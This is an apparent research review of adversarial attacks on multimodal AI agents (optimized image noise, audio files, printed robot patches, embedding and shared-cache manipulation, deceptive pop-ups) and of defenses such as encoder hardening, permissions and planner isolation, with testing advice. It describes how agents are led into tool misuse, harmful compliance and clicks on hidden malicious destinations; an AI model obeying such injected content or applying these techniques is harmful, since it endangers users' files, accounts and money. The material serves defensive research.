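The attack is difficult because a small image has to produce the right choice on many different pages. The researchers had the weights of every model they attacked, the largest with 34 billion parameters. They swapped the image inside their own browser, and Aichberger and colleagues inserted their patch into the screenshots, so neither study shows how well the attacks work after a website compresses uploaded pictures.

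### Recordings and voice agents

Attackers can reach a voice agent through an online video, a meeting they take part in, or a recording that the agent downloads by itself. The audio arrives as a file or digital stream, so no loudspeaker or room distorts the attacker's samples. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* says that attacks that exist only as files have limited practical value. That view made more sense when speech recognizers mostly took input from microphones than it does for agents that collect media from the web.

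Chen and colleagues tested their recordings on commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral through the companies' APIs. They built the recordings using openly available versions of two of the models and kept only those that had worked on these versions. The agents misused a tool, for example by downloading a file, in 58% of trials on Microsoft's model, 65% on Mistral's smaller model and 41% on Mistral's larger one.

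The attacks caused tool misuse even though the attackers didn't know how the commercial agents formatted their tool instructions. But the tests used models with tools attached, not finished products on phones or smart speakers. In the local tests, Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending an email, and an attack that needed two tools in a row succeeded only 59% of the time.

A microphone gives the attacker much less precision, and people can typically hear attacks that survive playback in a room. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of audio agents, concludes that researchers have not sufficiently evaluated attacks that begin with speech and end in a consequential action.

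### Patterns in front of a robot

Robots that run on vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. An outsider can't edit the camera's pixels but can put a printed pattern in view. The camera captures the pattern from changing angles, in changing light, and often with an arm or object in front of it. To affect the robot reliably, the pattern has to work in all these conditions, so the attacker can't rely on exact pixel values.

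In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulated a square patch 25 centimeters wide with 50 by 50 colored cells, or 7,500 values. They placed the patch under an object that the robot had to move and optimized the patch to disturb the model's last internal vectors before it produced an action. The table shows how often FastWAM and LaWAM completed their tasks. The attackers had only FastWAM's weights.

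| Patch | FastWAM | LaWAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 99% |
| Random colors | 62.3% | 92.3% |
| Optimized | 32.5% | about 37% |

On FastWAM, a random patch caused about half of the damage, so much of the effect came from having an unfamiliar object on the table. On LaWAM, the random patch did little, so the optimized patch's success there is better evidence of a real attack. Liu and colleagues could move the same patch to choose which object the robot would fail to handle, but they did not choose what the robot would do instead. FastWAM outputs 32 actions at a time, each made up of seven numbers, so dictating a movement would mean controlling 224 numbers.

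Printed patches have also disrupted real robots. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), an 18-centimeter patch facing an overhead camera cut a robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. Some of that drop could again come from the patch's presence rather than its adversarial pattern.

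The effect also depends on how many cameras capture the attack. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that an adversarial object lowered a robot's success rate by 14% to 19% when it was visible to one camera and by 31% to 40% when it was visible to three. Cameras on the robot's wrists were more vulnerable than the one above it.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) comes closest to showing control over a robot's behavior. When the researchers held a printed patch in front of the camera, a real robot arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. In simulation, the robot failed 79% to 86% of the time under attacks built without access to the target model, compared with 24% with no patch and 40% with an ordinary patch.

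Holding one position takes much less control than directing a sequence of movements. Li and colleagues used one perturbation to produce different outputs for different driving and robot scenes, but they applied it only by editing the digital images.

### Embeddings and latent memory

A service that accepts raw embeddings gives an attacker the access that Fort assumed. Most commercial services accept text, images or sound instead, but operators of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, can choose to accept embeddings in place of text. Anyone who can send requests to such a server can set every number in every embedding. Most models run this way have public weights, so the attacker can usually compute gradients too.

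Ordinary retrieval systems use stored vectors only to find relevant documents. The language model receives the documents as text, so an outsider who writes one controls only tokens. Some newer designs feed the vectors themselves into the model.

*MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. A text encoder turns each document, or each piece of a long one, into a single vector and stores it. When a user asks a question, a trained module adjusts 16 vectors to the question and adds information to them from every stored document. It then converts them to the width of the language model's embeddings and puts them in front of the question. The language model, Qwen3-8B, receives these vectors and the question, but not the documents' text. On a fact-checking test, this gave 84.3% accuracy, compared with 80.4% when the model was given the text of all the documents.

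In Kuratov and colleagues' experiments, sixteen freely set vectors determined thousands of tokens, but someone who writes a document for this memory can't set its vector directly. They choose tokens, which the encoder compresses into one vector, and the module mixes that vector with those of all the other documents. An attacker with write access to the store could set the vector directly, but the module would still mix it with the others. The module also normalizes every stored vector, so an attacker can't gain influence just by making one larger.

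In tests on books and films, the system did better than text retrieval on "how" and "why" questions but worse on "who" and "which" questions, where the answer is often a name in the text. Fallahpour and colleagues suggest that compression keeps a document's overall structure but loses its exact words. A planted document may therefore be better at inserting a false claim than at making the model output a particular web address. An attacker might do better by searching for text that produces a useful vector, and both the encoder and the language model are open.

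This kind of memory can also grow without anyone deciding to add a document. In a text-based game, the system stored each of the agent's turns and used them later. A web agent that did the same would store whatever outsiders had shown it.

### Agents that share activations

Agents normally send each other text, but some newer systems pass the key-value cache instead, so the receiving model doesn't have to process the same text again. According to *KVMARK* (2026), agents with the same architecture can use each other's caches directly. Agents with different architectures need a conversion step, as in Cache-to-Cache, one of several such systems listed in *LCGuard* (2026). Most of these systems are still research designs.

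*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studied a team in which each specialist agent saw part of the evidence. The specialists sent a coordinator short written statements along with their full caches, which came to about 279 megabytes (2.2 billion bits) per question, nominally about 1,900 times as much as a 224 by 224 color image. The team answered 34% of 65 questions exactly, compared with 23% when the agents exchanged only text.

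An attacker who controlled a specialist and had the coordinator's weights could change the cache without changing the written statement. This cut the share of exact answers from 32% to 8%, and a check for abnormally large values did not detect it. On 100 questions from another test, the share fell from 47% to 16%. Random corruption also brought accuracy close to zero, so ruining the answers doesn't require precise changes. These results don't measure how much text an attacker could dictate through this channel, though a freely optimized cache has made a model of similar size reproduce thousands of tokens.

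To write to the cache, an outsider has to run one of the agents, supply its model or break into the server. This could become easier as companies combine agents from different suppliers. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent-in-the-Middle* that shared caches may also help an outsider who can only write text. They tested Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore instructions in documents and web pages. When it read the documents itself, it followed a planted instruction 0.4% of the time. When a smaller model read them and passed on a converted cache, Meta-SecAlign-8B followed the instruction up to 44.2% of the time.

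The rate was still 31.9% when the undefended version of the same model read the documents and passed on its cache unconverted, so the conversion wasn't the main cause. Most of the protection therefore came from how the defended model processes untrusted text, a step the shared cache skipped.

Attackers who had all the weights also gained more control. Optimizing 20 extra tokens through the smaller model and the conversion made a Llama model comply with 92.5% of harmful requests, compared with 37.5% for an ordinary token attack on the same model. Both attacks used the same number of tokens, so the extra control came from the path the text took rather than from a larger input. Baser and colleagues did not test attackers who write arbitrary values into the cache, and they describe their results for attacker-controlled models as a lower bound.

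### Optimized noise or readable instructions?

These attacks were all experiments, so they don't show which methods criminals use against real agents, but they do suggest when each method works better. In the WebMirage tests, readable instructions added to an item's text made agents click on it only 5% to 10% of the time, far less often than the optimized image did. Wu and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o, whose weights they didn't have. Readable text succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 10% for an altered image when the agent used no captions.

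An attacker who doesn't know which model will see the page has good reason to write instructions in plain language. Such instructions require no model weights, optimization or control over exact pixel values, and they survive resizing and compression as long as the model can still read the text. Optimized noise makes more sense against an agent built on a known open model, or when a person might notice the text. People can easily overlook this noise, so a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that nobody uses it.

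A third option is to add harmless-looking buttons and icons to the screen to draw the agent to the wrong place. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) present this attack in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*. They argue that commercial agents don't give attackers the access that optimized noise requires, and that better safety training increasingly blocks written instructions. Their attack tries several arrangements, keeps the best one and uses failed attempts to guide later ones, so it needs only the agent's responses. The attacker can misdirect a click this way without exact control over the output.

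## Which defenses should come first?

An outsider can attack the same agent with an optimized image, a readable pop-up or a misleading button, so a developer has to choose which attack to defend against first. One argument is for starting with continuous inputs, such as images, sound and embeddings. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes images as far more susceptible to manipulation than text.

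### The case for starting with continuous channels

The argument has three premises: continuous channels give attackers more control than text does, gradients make that control easy to find, and outsiders can reach these channels.

Experiments support the premise about control, but attackers need only a few bits to cause most harmful results other than long, exact text. Cutting an image's capacity from 600 bits to 60 would not stop an attacker who needs 4 bits to pick one of sixteen tools.

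The premise about gradients holds for attackers who have the weights of the model or a closely related model. Other attackers can write instructions in plain language instead. Defenders can also use gradients to generate attacks to train against.

Someone who can put an image in front of an agent can often put text there too, which is the best objection to the premise about access. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used ordinary pop-ups that asked the agent to verify that it was human, sign in again or allow notifications. The button led to a download, a fake sign-in page or a permission request, but its destination appeared only in the page's code, not on the screen.

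With no defense, the pop-ups succeeded 92% of the time against an agent that sees only screenshots, and 89% against one that also receives a list of the page's elements. A language model then rewrote the pop-ups using feedback from each defense, with at most ten attempts per page. Success averaged about 92% for both agents, across 10 defense setups for one and 11 for the other. Pages that had worked also succeeded 84% to 95% of the time on two other open models.

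These attacks used no pixel noise, so a defense against it would not have stopped them. The original agents ran on a small, open 8-billion-parameter model, and stronger models may resist such pop-ups much better. The case for defending continuous channels first is therefore strongest when attackers have the weights and the model already resists readable instructions, or when the harm depends on long, exact text.

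### What each kind of defense reduces

| Defense | What it reduces | Effect on readable instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the channel | The number of input bits that reach the model | None, as long as the text stays legible |
| Hardening the encoder | How far a small input change moves the model's vectors | None |
| Separating control from data | The influence of untrusted input on the model's goals | Can weaken them |
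| Limiting outputs | The actions that a controlled output can trigger | Blocks the forbidden actions, whatever caused them |

### Narrowing the channel

A discrete image tokenizer gives the model a picture as a sequence of entries from a fixed list, called a codebook. An encoder turns the picture into vectors, and the tokenizer replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry. This step, called quantization, could help because the sequence holds far fewer bits than the pixels, and because a change too small to move a vector to another entry disappears.

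Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked two discrete image tokenizers, TiTok and UniTok, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, and found that quantization alone gave almost no protection. One of their attacks pushes the encoder's vectors away from their original values before quantization, and it needs neither the codebook nor the language model. On two versions of TiTok that use 128 tokens per image, even attacks that failed to fool the system changed about 125 of the tokens on average. The encoder had evidently turned tiny pixel changes into large vector changes before the tokenizer quantized them.

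Counting bits also shows why narrowing the input isn't enough. With a codebook of 4,096 entries, 128 tokens would hold 1,536 bits. That is far less than the 1.2 million bits in a 224 by 224 image, but still far more than the 10 bits needed to pick one of 1,000 labels.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then retrained only the encoder, using adversarial training:

min_θ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} Σᵢ ‖hᵢ^θ(x + δ) − hᵢ^orig(x)‖².

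The inner step searches for the pixel change δ, within the budget ε, that moves the vectors hᵢ furthest from the original encoder's vectors for the unaltered picture x. The outer step adjusts the encoder's weights θ to reduce that distance. The table gives average accuracy under attacks on the whole system. FuseLIP matches pictures to text and is built on TiTok. The last two columns cover a language model that uses UniTok to answer questions about pictures.

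| Budget used in training | UniTok labels, no attack | UniTok labels, 4/255 | FuseLIP, no attack | FuseLIP, 4/255 | Questions, no attack | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 84.1% | 0.0% | 77.3% | 0.6% | 66.9% | 6.4% |
| 4/255 | 82.4% | 36.0% | 74.6% | 27.0% | 62.5% | 35.2% |
| 8/255 | 77.8% | 50.1% | 72.2% | 38.3% | 59.1% | 39.4% |
| 12/255 | 72.8% | 51.5% | 68.1% | 40.0% | 57.5% | 40.0% |
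| 16/255 | 66.7% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 40.6% | 54.6% | 38.6% |

For the language model, training at 8/255 recovered 33 points of accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 8 points. Training at larger perturbation limits lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures further and recovered almost no additional accuracy under attack.

Retraining the encoder alone was also faster, taking 1.17 seconds per training picture on a small version of FuseLIP, compared with 2.56 for the whole system. In a separate comparison, training a whole classifier gave more robustness on the task it was trained for. But moving its tokenizer back into FuseLIP cut accuracy on a retrieval task from 72% to 15%, even without an attack.

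Robustness also improved against the attacker's strictest goal. In a few examples at 4/255, the original language model wrote the attacker's chosen request to transfer money, while the retrained one still described the picture. Bhagwatkar and colleagues give no success rate for these attacks.

### Hardening the encoder

Bhagwatkar and colleagues adapted this training from FARE, a 2024 method for hardening CLIP. Many vision-language models use CLIP as their continuous encoder. FARE keeps the hardened encoder's vectors close to CLIP's, so developers can swap the hardened encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest.

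Later methods that keep this convenience have improved on FARE only slightly. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains the encoder to match altered pictures to their captions. With this encoder, LLaVA answered 24.5% of questions correctly under a 4/255 attack, compared with 23.6% with FARE. Without an attack, its accuracy was 47.5%, compared with 48.1% with FARE. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains CLIP on altered web images and their accompanying text. Its encoder classified 56% of unaltered images correctly, but only 34% under a strong attack at 1/255.

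Malik and colleagues gained more by dropping the requirement that the encoder stay close to CLIP. They trained LLaVA around an encoder that other researchers had trained against attacks from the start, on web-scale image-text pairs. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions.

| LLaVA's vision encoder | No attack | Strong attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 54.6% | 0% |
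| FARE | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Trained against attacks from the start | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on attacks | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The last step works only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with its standard CLIP encoder on attacks, accuracy without an attack fell to 36.5% and accuracy under attack stayed at zero.

These rates measure disruption. Attacks that tried to force a specific caption succeeded nearly every time against standard LLaVA and mostly succeeded against FARE at 8/255. The encoder trained from the start suppressed them at both 4/255 and 8/255, even with 10,000 optimization steps. The test used only 25 pictures with three target captions each, but it suggests that hardening can remove an attacker's exact control over the output well before it prevents wrong answers.

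For a computer-use agent, the most important drawback may be that the model reads text less accurately. On questions about text in pictures, LLaVA's accuracy without an attack fell from 42.9% with CLIP to 31.0% with FARE and 39.0% with the encoder trained from the start.

Adding random noise to every image before the model processes it is a defense that takes much less compute. On standard LLaVA, this raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker optimized over many random noise patterns. Malik and colleagues caution that it does not protect against attackers who know everything about the defense and adapt to it.

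All of these tests limit how far each pixel can change, but an attacker who controls an advertisement can often set its pixels to any value. A hardened encoder that reads text well will also pass on the text of a malicious pop-up.

### Separating control from data

An ordinary language model has to infer from its input what kind of text to write. If c is the text so far and f is a property such as the topic, its prediction is

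p(next token | c) = Σ_f p(next token | c, f) · p(f | c).

Anyone who writes part of c can shift p(f | c), the model's estimate of f. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to receive f through a separate encoder instead. The model's text generator can read the encoder's contents but can't change them. The properties in f come from 844 groups of features that a sparse autoencoder found in another model, and Mancelle learned to rely on them from the start of training.

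In the tests, the researchers set a concept for the model to express, and an attacker added a suffix to the user's instruction to try to make the model drop it. Another language model scored how strongly each reply expressed the concept. Using four free soft tokens, the attacker reduced the score to 81% of its original value. Using four mixtures of real token embeddings, the attacker reduced it only to 91% to 92%, even with four times as many optimization steps. Most of the control that embeddings add over tokens therefore did little against the separate channel.

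Other models usually kept about half of the score or less under these attacks when ordinary prompts or small fine-tuned additions set the concept. Against an attacker who searched for readable suffixes, Mancelle kept 88% to 92% of the score, while two other models steered by prompts kept 19% and 26%.

The protection covers the input but not the model's internals. Mancelle also attaches extra vectors to each token and feeds them into 14 of its layers. An attack that set those vectors directly removed most of the steering. Writing into the activations weakened Mancelle's steering about as much as it weakened steering added after training.

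Keeping a reply on a topic is also easier than making an agent ignore a malicious instruction. The study did not test that harder task, images or sound. During normal use, the model itself predicts the properties of the next stretch of text, and Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might influence those predictions through the text.

A developer has to build this defense in from the beginning. Labeling the training data took 5% to 10% of the compute because the researchers reused the same data many times. Without that reuse, they estimate that labeling would take about half as much compute as training. Mancelle scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for a similar model, and the researchers attribute the gap to the repeated data.

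### Limiting what outputs can do

Permissions, confirmation and isolation work whatever channel an attack comes through, because they restrict what the agent can do afterward. Anthropic notes that browser agents can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, all of which an attacker can exploit. If a task doesn't need downloads, removing that permission stops every attack that depends on downloading a file. *CARI* (2026) lists several systems of this kind. Progent lets developers set an agent's tool privileges, IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions separately, and FIDES labels data so that rules can limit what untrusted data influences.

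With confirmation, the agent asks the user before taking a risky step. This fails if the user approves without checking, and a fake sign-in request can look as ordinary to a person as it does to an agent. Showing the real destination would help, because the pop-ups in Zhang and colleagues' tests hid it.

Isolation goes further by keeping the part of the agent that makes decisions away from anything an outsider can alter. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planning model writes a complete program before the agent looks at the screen. A separate vision model then reports the details the program needs, such as whether a cookie notice is visible or where a button is. An attacker can make the vision model report something false but can't add a step to the program.

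The program still depends on those answers. Foerster and colleagues' plans contain about 40 branches on average, so an attacker who falsifies the answers could gain up to 40 bits of control if each branch is a yes-or-no choice that runs once. Each click on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen could add 21 bits. The attacker can use those bits only within the planned steps, but a click's effect depends on what is under it.

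Foerster and colleagues exploited this with a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, which sent the agent to the attacker's site. Optimized noise added to an advertisement also made the vision model return believable but false coordinates. The noise worked even when a second model checked the answers under settings that raised many false alarms. Isolation therefore doesn't remove the need for a robust encoder.

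Isolation also makes the agent less useful. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without isolation, the isolated agent solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five. For a small open model, the success rate rose from 24.4% to 29.0% with isolation, but the isolated agent had three attempts per task. Its first-attempt rate, which is comparable to the 24.4%, was about 22%. Isolation used 1.88 times as many language-model tokens, and adding the second checking model raised this to 6.57 times.

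Some defenses try to judge each page or action instead of setting fixed limits. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on their attack pages, which cut the attacks' success rate to zero. But the detector also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 77% for the other agent. The harmless pop-ups looked like the harmful ones, so appearance did not reliably distinguish them. A check on where the button leads would test what makes a pop-up harmful.

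### An allocation example

Suppose an agent shops and fills in forms for its users, and 100 attacks on it would succeed without any defense, 90 through readable text and 10 through optimized pixels. Suppose also that 90 of the 100 end in a download, a sign-in or a permission grant on an unfamiliar site, and that 80 of the 100 need a step that a fixed plan wouldn't contain.

| Measure | Attacks stopped | Useful work lost | Attacks stopped per 1% of work lost |
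|---|---|---|---|
| Block those three actions on unapproved sites | 90 | 5% | 18 |
| Isolate the planner | 80 | 43% | 1.9 |
| Harden the encoder | 10 | 9% | 1.1 |

The attack counts and the 5% loss from the rule are assumptions. The 43% comes from Foerster and colleagues' results with five attempts. The 9% is the relative drop in reading accuracy with Malik and colleagues' encoder, and it only roughly approximates the share of tasks lost. In the example, the hardened encoder stops every pixel attack, which is a generous assumption.

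Under these assumptions, the rule should come first by a wide margin. The ten attacks it doesn't block use permitted actions, such as buying the wrong product. If most of them rely on optimized pixels, hardening the encoder is a sensible second step.

The order can change with how much work the rule blocks and what share of attacks use pixels. An agent that has to sign up for services on unfamiliar sites might lose 20% of its work to the rule, which would then stop only 4.5 attacks per 1% lost. Hardening the encoder would do better than that if more than about 40 of the 100 attacks used pixels. The share could easily be that high if the model already resists readable instructions. If it stopped 85 of the 90 text attacks, two-thirds of the remaining 15 attacks would use pixels.

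The choice of defense also depends on the type of harm. If the harm is a false summary that the user reads, blocking downloads and sign-ins won't prevent it, so the developer has to protect the encoder or separate instructions from data. If a single wrong payment would be disastrous, the drawbacks of isolation may be acceptable. Hardening also takes less work per system when many products share one encoder.

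### What should developers test?

| Channel | Attacks to run | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | Plain requests, many random variations and a strong token search | Success after different numbers of tries |
| Images | Optimized pixels through the encoder and the whole model, a patch with no pixel limit, and readable text | Exact text, chosen meaning and disruption, each separately |
| Audio | Altered files of several lengths, also played through a loudspeaker | The longest text the model reproduces exactly |
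| Embeddings | Free soft tokens, especially if the service accepts vectors | Exact text without teacher forcing |
| Activations and caches | Altered cache entries, if agents share caches | Effect on the final answer or action |

Beyer and colleagues found that embedding attacks offer a quick estimate of how well a model will resist text attacks, even when outsiders can't set its embeddings. For agents, developers should also count completed harmful actions and false alarms on ordinary tasks.

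The attacker in these tests should know how the defense works. Zhang and colleagues' original pop-ups succeeded 24% of the time against a screenshot agent protected by SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots, but pop-ups adapted to the detector succeeded 78% of the time. Most of SnapGuard's early alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, which the attacker could pass by changing the background.

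Current system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models, mostly divide these results by where the agent works. Anthropic, for example, tests coding, computer use and browser use separately. Results can differ greatly between settings. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that injected instructions never worked in a constrained coding environment. On a graphical interface without extra safeguards, they worked 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the second rate to 57.1%.

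Later models did much better. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often than attacks typed straight into the chat, which rarely worked.

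A browser score covers both readable text and everything else on the page, so a low rate doesn't show how the model would handle optimized pixels. Separate rates for readable text, pixels optimized on other models, and pixels optimized with the model's own weights would show developers whether the encoder is their weakest point.
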